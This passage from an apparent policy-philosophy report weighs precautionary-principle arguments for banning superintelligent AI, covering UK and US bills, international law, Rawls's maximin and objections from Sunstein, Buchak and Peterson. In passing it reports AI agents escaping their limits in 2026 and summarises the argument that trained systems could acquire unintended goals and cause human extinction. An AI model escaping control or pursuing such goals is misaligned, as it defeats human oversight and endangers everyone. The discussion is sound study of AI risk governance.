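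The only part of the bill that uses the word "precautionary" is much milder than the ban. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions for AI developers, but would first give Parliament a "precautionary assessment" of the threats they had in mind. They would have to provide evidence or reasoning that the precautions were adequate and went no further than those threats required. The burden on a developer would also have to be proportionate to the risk that its work would improve a precursor skill. The government would therefore have to justify these restrictions, whereas the ban would need no further justification once Parliament had passed it.

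*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to back the bill, saying it was not the "right approach", and was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The government's position is close to the weak principle. In December 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The day before Sobel introduced his bill, Narayan described several cases that summer in which AI agents had escaped their limits (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). He concluded that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents", and set out spending on cyber defence, biosecurity and responses to future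 incidents.

Narayan's reasoning is persuasive for the incidents he described, all of which began in testing or development environments. It is less persuasive for superintelligence, because a more capable system might defeat controls that would have contained the agents of 2026. Narayan himself warned of a significant risk to public safety if capabilities advance faster than the means of controlling them.

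The government has since moved towards tighter control. In October it proposed powers to inspect AI companies and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). On 30 November, Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Sobel could agree with that, but the two differ over what should happen when nobody can show whether humans would keep control of a particular system. A principle of human control does not settle that question until somebody assigns the burden of proof.

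### Bans that do not depend on uncertainty

Many people who want to ban superintelligence do not rely on the disqualification rule. The best-known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that any superintelligence built with methods like today's will cause human extinction.

Developers train a modern AI system until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system can behave well in training while acquiring goals that nobody intended. In their view, a superintelligence with such goals would have uses for the resources that people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it. They admit that they cannot foresee how this would happen, but they do not think they need to, just as someone playing a much stronger chess engine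 can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

This is a claim to know a great deal about the outcome, and critics have to attack it as such. They might argue that training instils goals more reliably than Yudkowsky and Soares think, or that systems will improve slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. If critics refuted every step but could not show that superintelligence was safe, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their argument for a ban, but the case for the disqualification rule would be unaffected because the probability would still be unknown.

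Supporters of the American bill make both kinds of argument. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". He gave no odds and objected to gambling with such stakes. The article also quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who said that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" on the current path.

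It is harder to tell whether the politicians are arguing from uncertainty or from a known danger. Sanders stresses that the heads of AI companies admit they do not fully understand their technology, which sounds like an argument from uncertainty, but he adds that it is escaping their control. Sobel told Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". Strictly, that means only that nobody knows a method of control, which is compatible with a high, low or unknown chance of disaster. But he went on to describe superintelligence as an uncontrollable force that would put the country's security in jeopardy, so he seems to be arguing from a known danger.

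The difference affects how long a ban should last. People who want a ban because the risk is unknown have reason to prefer something like the 2025 Statement, which specifies what would lift the prohibition, since the risk may later become known. A ban with no such condition makes more sense for those who think superintelligence is dangerous by its nature, or that no evidence gathered beforehand could be good enough. Sanders and Casar chose a permanent ban, and Sobel's bill has no clause that would lift its prohibition if somebody proved a system safe. Neither choice follows from the fact that the risk is currently unmeasured.

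### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though scientists do not agree on its probability. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and now extends to threats to human existence. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

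Each step is open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours "remain debated". In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. Rio's Principle 15 concerns the environment, and states are to apply it "according to their capabilities". Extending it to AI requires an analogy, but a plausible one, since the case for taking precautions to protect humanity is at least as strong as the case for taking them to protect the environment.

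A larger problem for supporters of a ban is that the duty, even if it exists, is weak. Druzin and colleagues describe the principle much as Rio does, as a rule against postponing preventive measures for lack of certainty. Courts have been reluctant to go further. In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case, Argentina argued that a precautionary approach required Uruguay to prove that a mill on their shared river would not cause significant environmental damage. The International Court of Justice accepted that such an approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty between the two countries, but held that this did not reverse the burden of proof.

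The right to life does not support the disqualification rule, which does not allow costs to be weighed. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, interprets the right as requiring states to take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats from private companies. It does not require measures that would put a disproportionate burden on the state, so a state can weigh their costs. Druzin and colleagues argue reasonably that a state may not ignore the risk of extinction simply because nobody can measure it. But a state could probably meet that duty by making developers test their systems and submit to inspection, while still allowing them to build more powerful ones.

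## Rawls's argument for attending to the worst case

International law lets states count the cost of protecting people from a catastrophe, so a defender of the disqualification rule needs another reason to base the decision on the worst case. John Rawls offered one in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Stephen Gardiner built on it in his 2006 principle for environmental policy. Both rely on maximin, the rule of judging each option by its worst outcome.

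### How maximin works

Gardiner explains maximin with an example that Sunstein quotes. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B because its worst outcome, the slap, is better than being shot. The $100 doesn't affect the choice, and applying the rule requires ranking the outcomes but not estimating their probabilities.

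Most people would probably choose B too if they knew nothing about the odds. Sunstein points out that A might be better if they knew the odds. Suppose A pays the $100 with a probability of 99.99999%, and B leads to the slap with the same probability. Choosing A then carries a one in ten million chance of getting shot, which many people would accept.

As Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), everyday life is full of such cases. He imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires taking a flight. The plane might crash, and death is worse than a bad job, so maximin requires staying in New York, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. The same reasoning would rule out crossing a street or driving over a bridge.

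According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought maximin was "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty" and defended its use only in special circumstances.

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's addition

Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would have in it. They might turn out to be rich or poor, and they might belong to a religious minority. They choose once and cannot renegotiate. Rawls thought that people in this situation should follow maximin because three conditions hold:

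1. They have no reliable basis for estimating probabilities.
2. They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept.

People who gamble under these conditions could lose what matters most to them for the chance of gaining things they can do without. For instance, Rawls thought that nobody with sincere religious or moral convictions would risk the freedom to practise them for the chance of a higher income. He called maximin a rule of thumb and thought the case for it was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest degree.

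Gardiner argues that people should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's conditions hold, a principle this report calls Rawlsian precaution. He thinks running the risk in those circumstances might well be "foolhardy". He also requires the threat to be realistic, because otherwise people could block any project by imagining a disaster it might cause.

Gardiner wanted a principle that fits cases where people already agree that precaution makes sense, such as buying insurance. Under his restrictions, Rawlsian precaution does not apply to examples like Harsanyi's flight, because the New Yorker can look up airlines' safety records and cares a great deal about the better job.

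The requirement that a threat be realistic is awkward for a principle about unknown probabilities because, as Sunstein observes, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged that its probability is tiny. The philosopher David Resnik, whose view is described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers one way around this by distinguishing plausibility from probability. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, based for example on precedents, analogies or its coherence with other knowledge. A regulator could then take a threat seriously without having a figure for its probability. The disqualification rule needs a similar test, because somebody has to decide which imagined catastrophes require a bound.

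### Applying the conditions to superintelligence

A simplified version of the decision about superintelligence has two options, and the results depend on whether people could control what they built.

| | If people could not control a superintelligence | If people could control it |
|---|---|---|
| Develop it | Human extinction | Very large gains in health, wealth and safety |
| Do not develop it, and keep using narrower AI | Life goes on with slower progress | Life goes on with slower progress |

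Maximin selects the bottom row, because slower progress is better than extinction. The table has the same form as Harsanyi's example, with narrower AI in place of the dull job and superintelligence in place of the flight to Chicago. A defender of maximin therefore has to explain why the two cases differ. (The table also assumes that nobody else builds a superintelligence and that a world without one faces no comparable danger, both of which critics dispute.)

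Flying and building a superintelligence differ most clearly in how much people know about the probabilities. Airlines have long safety records, while nobody has built a superintelligence, and no published estimate gives a low upper bound that the evidence supports. Rawls's condition also covers cases where people have only a very insecure basis for an estimate, so published figures alone do not show that the condition fails.

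People could hardly accept extinction, but they might accept smaller AI disasters, since a society could recover from a cyberattack that closed its banks for a week. The guaranteed minimum, which here is life without superintelligence, also has to be acceptable. It is acceptable to people who are content with their present lives, but not to everyone.

There is reasonable evidence that the threat is realistic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models whether rival countries would gain from a moratorium, uses a 15%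 chance of catastrophe based on surveys of researchers.

The threat could be plausible in Resnik's sense even if every such estimate were worthless. This is a possible reply to a sceptic who objects that a defender of the disqualification rule cannot call the estimates too unreliable to bound the risk and then use them to prove that it is serious. There are precedents for a loss of control, since OpenAI's agents broke their restrictions in 2026. They are weaker evidence that a loss of control could kill everyone, and a critic could doubt this while accepting that control could be lost.

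### Whether people could do without the gains

The condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy. Rawls requires people to care "very little, if anything" about what they might gain above the guaranteed minimum. Sunstein finds this implausible even for climate change, because following maximin would mean much higher energy prices and probably more unemployment and poverty. The possible gains from AI are also large, and some of them, such as a cure for a disease that is now untreatable, matter a great deal to the people who need them.

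A defender can answer that, without superintelligence, researchers could still use narrower AI to look for new drugs, and could develop more general systems slowly enough to test each one. Suppose that narrower AI would eventually help to cure nine of every ten diseases that a superintelligence could cure. The gain from taking the risk would then be the tenth cure and the earlier arrival of the other nine. This is a good answer if the proportion is that high, but nobody knows what it is. People who want superintelligence often expect it to do what narrower systems cannot. Sunstein thinks regulators should pay attention to such best cases, which "may promise miracles", as well as to the worst ones.

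It also matters whether people would lose the gains or only wait for them. If a society postponed superintelligence for ten years and then built it safely, later generations could still enjoy nearly all of its benefits, whereas nobody could enjoy them after extinction. This supports a moratorium much more strongly than a permanent ban. But even a moratorium would harm people who died during those ten years of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, asks whether slowing AI research would help prevent extinction or delay significant improvements in the lives of millions, but it could do both.

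Some defenders interpret the condition as a comparison. Gardiner argued that the costs of stabilising greenhouse gas emissions were large in absolute terms but manageable for the world economy, especially compared with what climate change might cost. Almost any gain looks small beside extinction, so superintelligence would easily meet the condition on this reading. But the reading may be too loose to exclude the examples that made maximin look absurd. If people count as caring little for a gain whenever the possible loss is much worse, then the New Yorker cares little for the Chicago job, because death is much worse than a dull job.

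The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different reading by the economist Jonathan Aldred, who thinks the condition holds when an outcome is so bad that no gain can outweigh it. This is easier to believe about extinction than about one person's death in a plane crash, since people regularly accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits. But anyone who accepts Aldred's reading still has to decide whether a small chance of extinction also outweighs every gain, including saving millions of lives.

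Rawls's own reasoning better explains why survival is special. He thought even a keen gambler should protect basic liberties, because someone born into a repressive society might never have another chance to gamble. Humanity is in a similar position with AI, because people can pursue the benefits they hope for later only if they are still alive.

This argument works less well for people whose lives are already in danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a choice between two lotteries, one that pays either nothing or *n* and another that pays either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is 1,000, maximin selects the second, giving up a possible 1,000 for a guaranteed 0.001. This is usually foolish, but it would be sensible for someone who needed 0.001 to stay alive. By the same logic, a patient who will die without a new treatment has reason to take the gamble, because the safe option does not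 save them. The condition about gains is therefore most plausible for people who are already secure, and a government that relied on it would give those people's position more weight than the patient's.

### The charge of triviality

Sunstein objects that Rawlsian precaution is trivial when precautions cost little or nothing and controversial when they are expensive. If people could remove an unquantifiable danger of catastrophe for $1, they should obviously pay, and Rawls's argument is not needed to show this. Policy disputes usually arise because precautions are expensive. In those cases people care about what they would give up, so the principle does not apply. A defender could apply the principle more widely by dropping the condition about gains, but would then have to explain why people should ignore large benefits.

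Gardiner could reply that the principle still helps people see what they disagree about. He thinks the dispute over climate policy is about whether the principle's conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable. People who disagree about superintelligence could similarly focus on how much benefit narrower AI would bring. This is useful, but they would still have to settle the hardest part of the decision on other grounds.

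Sunstein wants to build on Rawls and Gardiner. He thinks regulators should ask how much worse the worst outcome is than the others and how much they would lose by following maximin. They can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. In one of his examples, the first option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of -5, while the second has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of -6. Regulators following maximin would choose the first, giving up 5 in the best case to gain 1 in the worst. That choice might make sense if the difference between -5 and -6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it hardly matters.

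His other example is a new technology that, compared with a ban, would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million a year at worst. Maximin requires the ban. If these were the only possible outcomes, a ban would have the better expected result only if the probability of the loss was above 99.5%:

2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 10) = 0.995

The proportions are very different for extinction. Suppose it would be a thousand times as bad as the gains from superintelligence would be good. The same calculation then gives

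1 ÷ (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001

A ban would have the better expected result if the probability of extinction were above about 0.1%. Even the sceptics' final estimate in the 2023 study was slightly higher, at 0.12%. The figure of a thousand is only an illustration, but it shows why maximin is more attractive for extinction than for Sunstein's technology. If the true probability were one in a billion, the same calculation would favour going ahead, but maximin would still require a ban.

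### The charge of infinite risk aversion

The economist Richard Musgrave, whom Sunstein quotes, objected that only people with infinite risk aversion would choose maximin. They would give up any gain, however large, for even the smallest improvement in the worst outcome. Sunstein illustrates the objection with two options. The first has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The second has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of an outcome just short of terrible. Someone following maximin would have to choose the second option, which hardly anyone would want.

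Harsanyi similarly objects that people who follow maximin behave as if the worst outcome had a probability of one, or nearly one. They may insist that they never assigned it a probability, but they still bear the consequences if their choice is foolish.

Sunstein replies that the charge of infinite risk aversion assumes that people know the probabilities. In his example, the first option looks better because the reader knows the terrible outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance. Under pure Knightian uncertainty nobody has that information, so people who choose the safer option do not show that they would give up everything to avoid a tiny risk. He concedes that the charge can succeed under bounded uncertainty. If people knew that the probability of a terrible outcome was between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin could still require them to give up a great deal to eliminate the risk.

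This reply suits the disqualification rule, which applies only when nobody has a credible bound, but it does not fully answer Harsanyi. A regulator who bans a technology without believing that disaster is likely has made no mistake about the probability, but the public still loses the benefits if the technology was harmless. Harsanyi also accepts that maximin gives reasonable results when it leads to much the same choices as maximising expected utility, which means choosing the option with the best probability-weighted average outcome. For superintelligence, the two rules might agree if the risk is 1% and disagree if it is one in a billion. A regulator who cannot tell which case applies does not know whether maximin gives a reasonable result.

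Some of Harsanyi's other examples are less relevant. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, and helping the worst-off person means treating the one who is also dying of cancer. This example challenges maximin as a standard of fair distribution. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called that standard and the rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things". Someone could reject the standard and still use the rule to make decisions about AI.

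### Whether one rule can capture precaution

Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, rejects Gardiner's attempt to find a central principle. Using examples from navigation, she argues that precaution consists of many separate practices, each suited to a different stage of dealing with a problem. A ship's crew might post a lookout, slow down in fog and carry lifeboats, and it makes little sense to rank these by how precautionary they are. AI developers can likewise test a system before release, restrict its first users and keep the means to shut it down.

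Gardiner could accept much of this and still think his principle is right for cases that meet its conditions. Thalos's argument is more damaging to the disqualification rule, which prescribes the same remedy for every activity with an unbounded risk of catastrophe. If precautions should differ from stage to stage, the lack of a bound might justify stopping a system's release but not ending research on it.

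Stewart's objection is about consistency. Suppose a rule compares options only by their chance of catastrophe, and two AI systems each have a 1% chance of causing one. The first has a 33% chance of curing a disease and a 66% chance of achieving little, while the second has a 66% chance of the cure and a 33% chance of achieving little. The rule treats the two systems as equally acceptable, but the second is clearly better because it is more likely to produce the cure and no more likely to cause a catastrophe.

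The philosopher Martin Peterson first proved that precautionary rules conflict with principles of this kind. Some defenders of precaution replied that his proofs did not cover the cases they cared about, in which people can compare neither the probabilities nor the values at stake. Stewart shows that the conflict remains in these cases too. A defender could let ordinary benefits break ties, but Stewart finds a conflict for another version of the principle that does not treat equal chances this way. The example above is less of a problem for the disqualification rule, because the rule determines only which activities must stop and leaves people free to compare the benefits of the rest.

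### Aversion to risk instead of unknown probabilities

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that worst-case reasoning needs a different foundation. She thinks risk avoidance is a better basis for the precautionary principle than ambiguity aversion. Ambiguity-averse people decide pessimistically when they cannot assign precise probabilities, whereas risk-avoidant people give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities.

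Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, works out an example with invented numbers. An "industrious" policy has a 5% chance of leading to drastic climate change, worth -10,000 to future people, and a 95% chance of an outcome worth 500. A precautionary policy has a 1% chance of the same disaster and a 99% chance of an outcome worth 0. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives

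Industrious: (0.05 × -10,000) + (0.95 × 500) = -25

Precautionary: (0.01 × -10,000) + (0.99 × 0) = -100

The industrious policy comes out ahead. A risk-avoidant person gives the better outcome less weight than its probability and the worse outcome more. In one version, the weight on the better outcome is its probability raised to the power of 2.5, so a 95% chance gets a weight of about 0.88, and the weight on disaster rises from 0.05 to about 0.12. The results become

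Industrious: (0.1204 × -10,000) + (0.8796 × 500) ≈ -764

Precautionary: (0.0248 × -10,000) + (0.9752 × 0) ≈ -248

The precautionary policy is now clearly better, although the benefits of the other policy could still outweigh the danger if they were large enough. Buchak thinks maximin is unreasonable because it gives those benefits no weight.

Maximin could not distinguish between these two policies, because the worst outcome is the same under both. This is a problem for Tokson, who calls AI "a prime example" of a technology that warrants maximin. He supports basic safety requirements for developers, such as those in California's proposed SB 1047. These requirements might make a catastrophe less likely but would not rule it out, so under strict maximin they would be no better than doing nothing. Buchak's method can count the reduced risk in their favor.

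If Buchak is right, the inability to quantify a risk has no special role in justifying caution. Someone who is cautious about an unknown chance of extinction would have the same kind of reason to be cautious about a known 1% chance. Rawls later moved in a similar direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to think that his argument depended mainly on the conditions about gains and unacceptable outcomes, and only slightly on the lack of probabilities. The disqualification rule depends mainly on the lack of probabilities, so Rawls's argument supports it less than it first appears to.

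Buchak's method still requires probabilities. She leaves open how a group should decide when those probabilities are imprecise or disputed, though she suggests that precaution may still follow if the probability of a bad outcome reaches some threshold in many models. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, makes a related objection to her use of the method for Rawls's original problem. The method requires people to assume that they are equally likely to occupy any position in society, and Weithman argues that they should not have this information. A government with no credible estimate of the probability of catastrophe from superintelligence could not apply Buchak's formula, even if it was sure how risk-avoidant it wanted to be.

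Buchak also argues that people who make decisions for others without knowing how they feel about risk should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. For example, a carpool driver whose seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them, but not to repair the belts first and arrive late. An AI company that risks a catastrophe is choosing for billions of people who have not agreed to the risk, which is a reason for caution whether or not anyone can measure it.

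The argument applies less clearly to extinction than to climate change. Future people would live with a damaged climate, but extinction would prevent them from existing, so it is harder to say that the decision wrongs them. AI might also bring enormous benefits to future people if it went well. Buchak acknowledges that policies with both wonderful and terrible possible outcomes raise questions that her simple example does not settle.

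### Which AI decisions meet the conditions

A system that only reads medical scans does not meet Rawls's conditions. It could make serious mistakes, but it has no realistic way to cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, and patients care about more accurate diagnoses. Nobody has calculated its chance of ending civilisation, but that is no reason to ban it.

The next general-purpose model is a harder case. If it is only slightly better than the current one, people would lose little by doing without it. The threat of catastrophe may also be realistic if the developer plans to use the model to automate AI research. But a regulator who refused every small improvement on these grounds would eventually deny people all the gains from better AI, even though each refusal seemed to deprive them of little. The regulator should therefore consider what people would lose from the whole series of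 refusals.

An emergency could change the answer. Suppose a deadly pandemic were spreading and only a powerful new AI system could design a vaccine in time. People would care a great deal about the gain from using it, and the worst outcome of withholding it might also be unacceptable. Rawls's conditions would then not hold, even if nobody could put an upper limit on the system's own risk of catastrophe.

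A temporary halt to superintelligence fits the conditions best, provided that other developers also stop and narrower AI remains available. People would then postpone much of the gain instead of losing it. Governments should still be wary of deciding too quickly that the conditions hold. Gardiner thought there was a reasonable case for applying them to genetically modified crops, and Jon Elster used similar reasoning about nuclear power. Sunstein now considers both examples "badly out of date".

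A permanent ban is harder to justify on Rawls's grounds, because his argument would apply only if people cared little about gains that they and their descendants would never receive.

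## Does strong precaution forbid every option?

Rawls's conditions restrict worst-case reasoning to a small set of decisions. The strong precautionary principle has no such restrictions, and critics object that it therefore forbids everything, including precautions. The disqualification rule may have the same flaw, because a ban on AI could also have consequences nobody can bound.

### Risks on both sides

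In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) objects that the strong principle gives no guidance because "it forbids all courses of action, including inaction". In one of his examples, the US government had to choose between limiting arsenic in drinking water to 50 parts per billion and setting a stricter limit of 10. In the worst case, the looser limit might lead to more than 100 deaths a year, so the strong principle seems to require the stricter one.

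But the stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year. Costly regulation makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. By one estimate, every $7 million of such costs leads to one death, so the stricter limit could itself kill nearly 30 people a year:

200 ÷ 7 ≈ 29

Other estimates are $15 million and $50 million per death. Sunstein does not endorse any of the estimates, and he does not need to, because the strong principle requires people to act on speculative evidence. If they must avoid anything that might kill, they cannot choose either limit.

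Regulation can also do harm by depriving people of benefits or exposing them to a different danger. Long drug trials protect patients from unsafe medicines but delay good ones, and a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks people miss these harms because they pay more attention to what a new technology might take from them than to what they would lose without it.

The disqualification rule is less vulnerable to this objection because it applies only to catastrophes. Thirty deaths a year from the cost of cleaner water would be serious but would not make the stricter limit intolerable under the rule. To show that the rule forbids halting AI, a critic has to show that a halt could cause a catastrophe whose probability nobody can bound. Some critics argue this, but their claim depends on evidence about halting AI and does not follow from the wording of the rule.

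A defender of strong precaution might say that the rule covers only activities, and that a halt is not an activity. Similarly, some philosophers defend precaution by arguing that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to do good. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that a government acts when it enacts a regulation. The government then causes any harm that results from the regulation, while the case for regulating rests on its duty to protect people. The distinction between the two duties therefore favours not regulating the technology.

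### Pascal's Wager and imagined catastrophes

Neil Manson, who divided precautionary principles into a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy, objects to a version he calls the catastrophe principle, which requires a remedy on the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe. His objection doesn't depend on evidence about side effects. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, compare it to a well-known reply to Pascal's Wager.

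Pascal argued that people should believe in the Christian God because unbelievers might suffer for eternity. Critics reply that God might reward people who follow the evidence and punish those who believe out of fear. The possibility of eternal punishment is then a reason both for and against belief. Manson argues that precautions have the same problem, because any precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe.

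For example, someone might want to ban superintelligence because it could conceivably kill everyone. A critic could answer that hostile aliens might destroy any civilisation without a superintelligence to defend it. This is absurd but possible, and nobody has statistics that would put a limit on its probability. If the disqualification rule required a calculated limit on the probability of every imaginable catastrophe, it would rule out the ban as well as the technology.

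Turner and Hartzell answer that Manson's argument defeats only the weakest possible knowledge condition. It does not affect a principle that requires some preliminary evidence that an activity will cause harm, since there is no evidence for the aliens. But they add that with the stronger condition, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. If the principle requires too much, it will no longer apply to the uncertain cases people wanted it for.

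Resnik's distinction between plausibility and probability helps address this difficulty for the disqualification rule. An engineer who finds a deep crack in a dam has good evidence of danger, even if nobody can calculate the chance that the dam will burst this winter.

### The threshold of realistic possibility

In *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, Hopster (2021) proposes that people should take precautions only against realistic possibilities. He accepts that weaker evidence can justify precautions when the possible harm is worse, but the threat must first be realistic. Some people fear that 5G phone networks will cause enormous damage to health. Hopster thinks this fear has no credible scientific basis, so the size of the imagined damage is irrelevant. Without this requirement, people could make up for having almost no evidence by imagining a worse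 disaster, and precautions against hostile aliens would again be justified.

Hopster suggests judging whether a possibility is realistic by asking whether scientists understand how the harm would come about, whether independent lines of evidence support it, how far experts agree, and whether there are precedents. The aliens fail every test. Extinction from AI does moderately well, since there are precedents for a loss of control but experts dispute how it would lead to extinction.

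Hopster also tries to reconcile Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic with the idea that its probability is unknown. He argues that Gardiner's principle makes sense only when probabilities are unclear, as they are for AI, rather than completely absent.

J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson raise a difficulty about applying the threshold when the evidence is unreliable. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of disaster, and analysts are 50% confident in the model. Multiplying these gives 5%. If their confidence fell to 1%, the result would be 0.1%, which might be too low for the disaster to count as realistic. The case for precaution would weaken as the evidence got worse, but Carter and Peterson think it should strengthen.

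Hopster replies that their intuition depends on letting the outcome vary. If scientists doubt a forecast that the North Sea will rise by at most one metre this century, they should also consider a rise of two metres, which is a reason for more caution. But once they have settled on two metres as the worst realistic case, weaker evidence for that figure is a reason to take it less seriously.

This works for sea levels but not so well for extinction. Extinction cannot get any worse, but its probability can be higher than the model suggests. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% if the model is right and 20% if it is wrong, and analysts are 50% confident in the model. The overall chance is then

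(0.5 × 1%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 10.5%

Hopster's multiplication would give only 0.5%, because it omits the chance of extinction if the model is wrong. A government should therefore not dismiss a threat just because the evidence for a low estimate is poor. Hopster also allows people to judge without probabilities whether a possibility is realistic, which seems the safer method for AI.

### Peterson's proof

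The objections so far concern what precaution forbids. Peterson's is about whether it is compatible with other principles of rational choice. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, gives a plain account of a proof that he published in 2006. He shows that the following four conditions cannot all be true:

- **Precaution:** if one act is more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, and the two catastrophes would be equally bad, people should prefer the other act.
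- **Archimedes:** if an act becomes less attractive because a good outcome gives way to a less good one, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe would exactly make up for it.
- **Dominance:** people should prefer an act that turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, and better in at least one case.
- **Total order:** people can rank all acts consistently.

The 2006 version of the precaution condition is weaker. It applies only if one act is "sufficiently" more likely than the other to cause the catastrophe and neither chance is negligible.

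*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) illustrates the Archimedean condition with two sets of probabilities. In the table, the catastrophe is the worst outcome, -10.

| | +10 | +5 | -5 | -10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second policy | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

The second policy is less likely to produce the best outcome, but also less likely to produce the catastrophe. Both policies have an average value of zero, so someone who trades risks against benefits in the usual way would think them equally good. Precaution instead requires the second policy, because its chance of catastrophe is ten percentage points lower. Peterson's proof uses rankings of likelihood instead of percentages and also needs the other two conditions, but this disagreement over whether the policies are equally good is the main source of the conflict.

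Peterson keeps the other three conditions and gives up precaution. Boyer-Kassem thinks a defender should reject the Archimedean condition instead. People who believe in precaution think that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to offset, so they never accepted that condition. This reply is convincing because the proof shows that people cannot accept both precaution and unrestricted trade-offs, but not which one they should give up.

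Boyer-Kassem's other objections are less useful for AI. He points out that Peterson assumes people know all the possible outcomes, whereas nobody foresaw the damage that chlorofluorocarbons would do to the ozone layer. But the disqualification rule is mostly about a known outcome, such as extinction, whose probability is unknown. He also shows that Peterson's condition can favour the more dangerous option, because it considers only the most likely way for each act to cause a catastrophe. If one repair method could kill a team in five ways, each with a 3% chance, and another in one way with a 10% chance, the condition favours the first, although its total risk is 15%. This is a problem with Peterson's wording, which a defender could fix by adding up the risks.

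Peterson would keep precaution as a rule about what to believe. In 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill after researchers gave them a new antibody at almost the same time. If the researchers had believed the drug was dangerous until they had evidence it was safe, they might have treated one volunteer at a time. Peterson argues that a precautionary rule about decisions would instead have prohibited most clinical trials.

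### Trade-offs between catastrophes and ordinary goods

Most defenders of precaution want to allow some trade-offs. Stefánsson (2018) notes in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that most people support AI research even if they know it may increase the risk of a catastrophe, because it promises safer roads and more accurate diagnoses. A precautionary rule can allow such trade-offs by ignoring either small differences in risk or risks below some limit. Stefánsson proves that each approach conflicts with another attractive principle.

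He replaces Peterson's Archimedean condition with a weaker one, which requires only that a better chance of ordinary goods can at least offset some increase in the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody has to say which benefit would offset it exactly. His other main assumption is transitivity, meaning that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

Suppose a regulator ignores differences in risk of less than one percentage point and considers four AI models in turn. The numbers are invented.

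| Model | Chance of catastrophe | Main gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | |
| B | 1.4% | More accurate diagnoses |
| C | 1.8% | Fewer deaths on the roads |
| D | 2.2% | Less pollution |

If each gain is large enough to offset an extra 0.4 points of risk, B is at least as good as A, C as B, and D as C. By transitivity, D is at least as good as A. But D's risk is 1.2 points higher than A's, so the precautionary rule requires the regulator to prefer A. A defender of the rule could deny that any benefit offsets even a small increase in risk, or could give up transitivity. Both replies are hard to accept, which is a serious problem for this version of precaution. The rule could also lead a regulator to approve a series of models, ending with one the regulator would have refused at the start.

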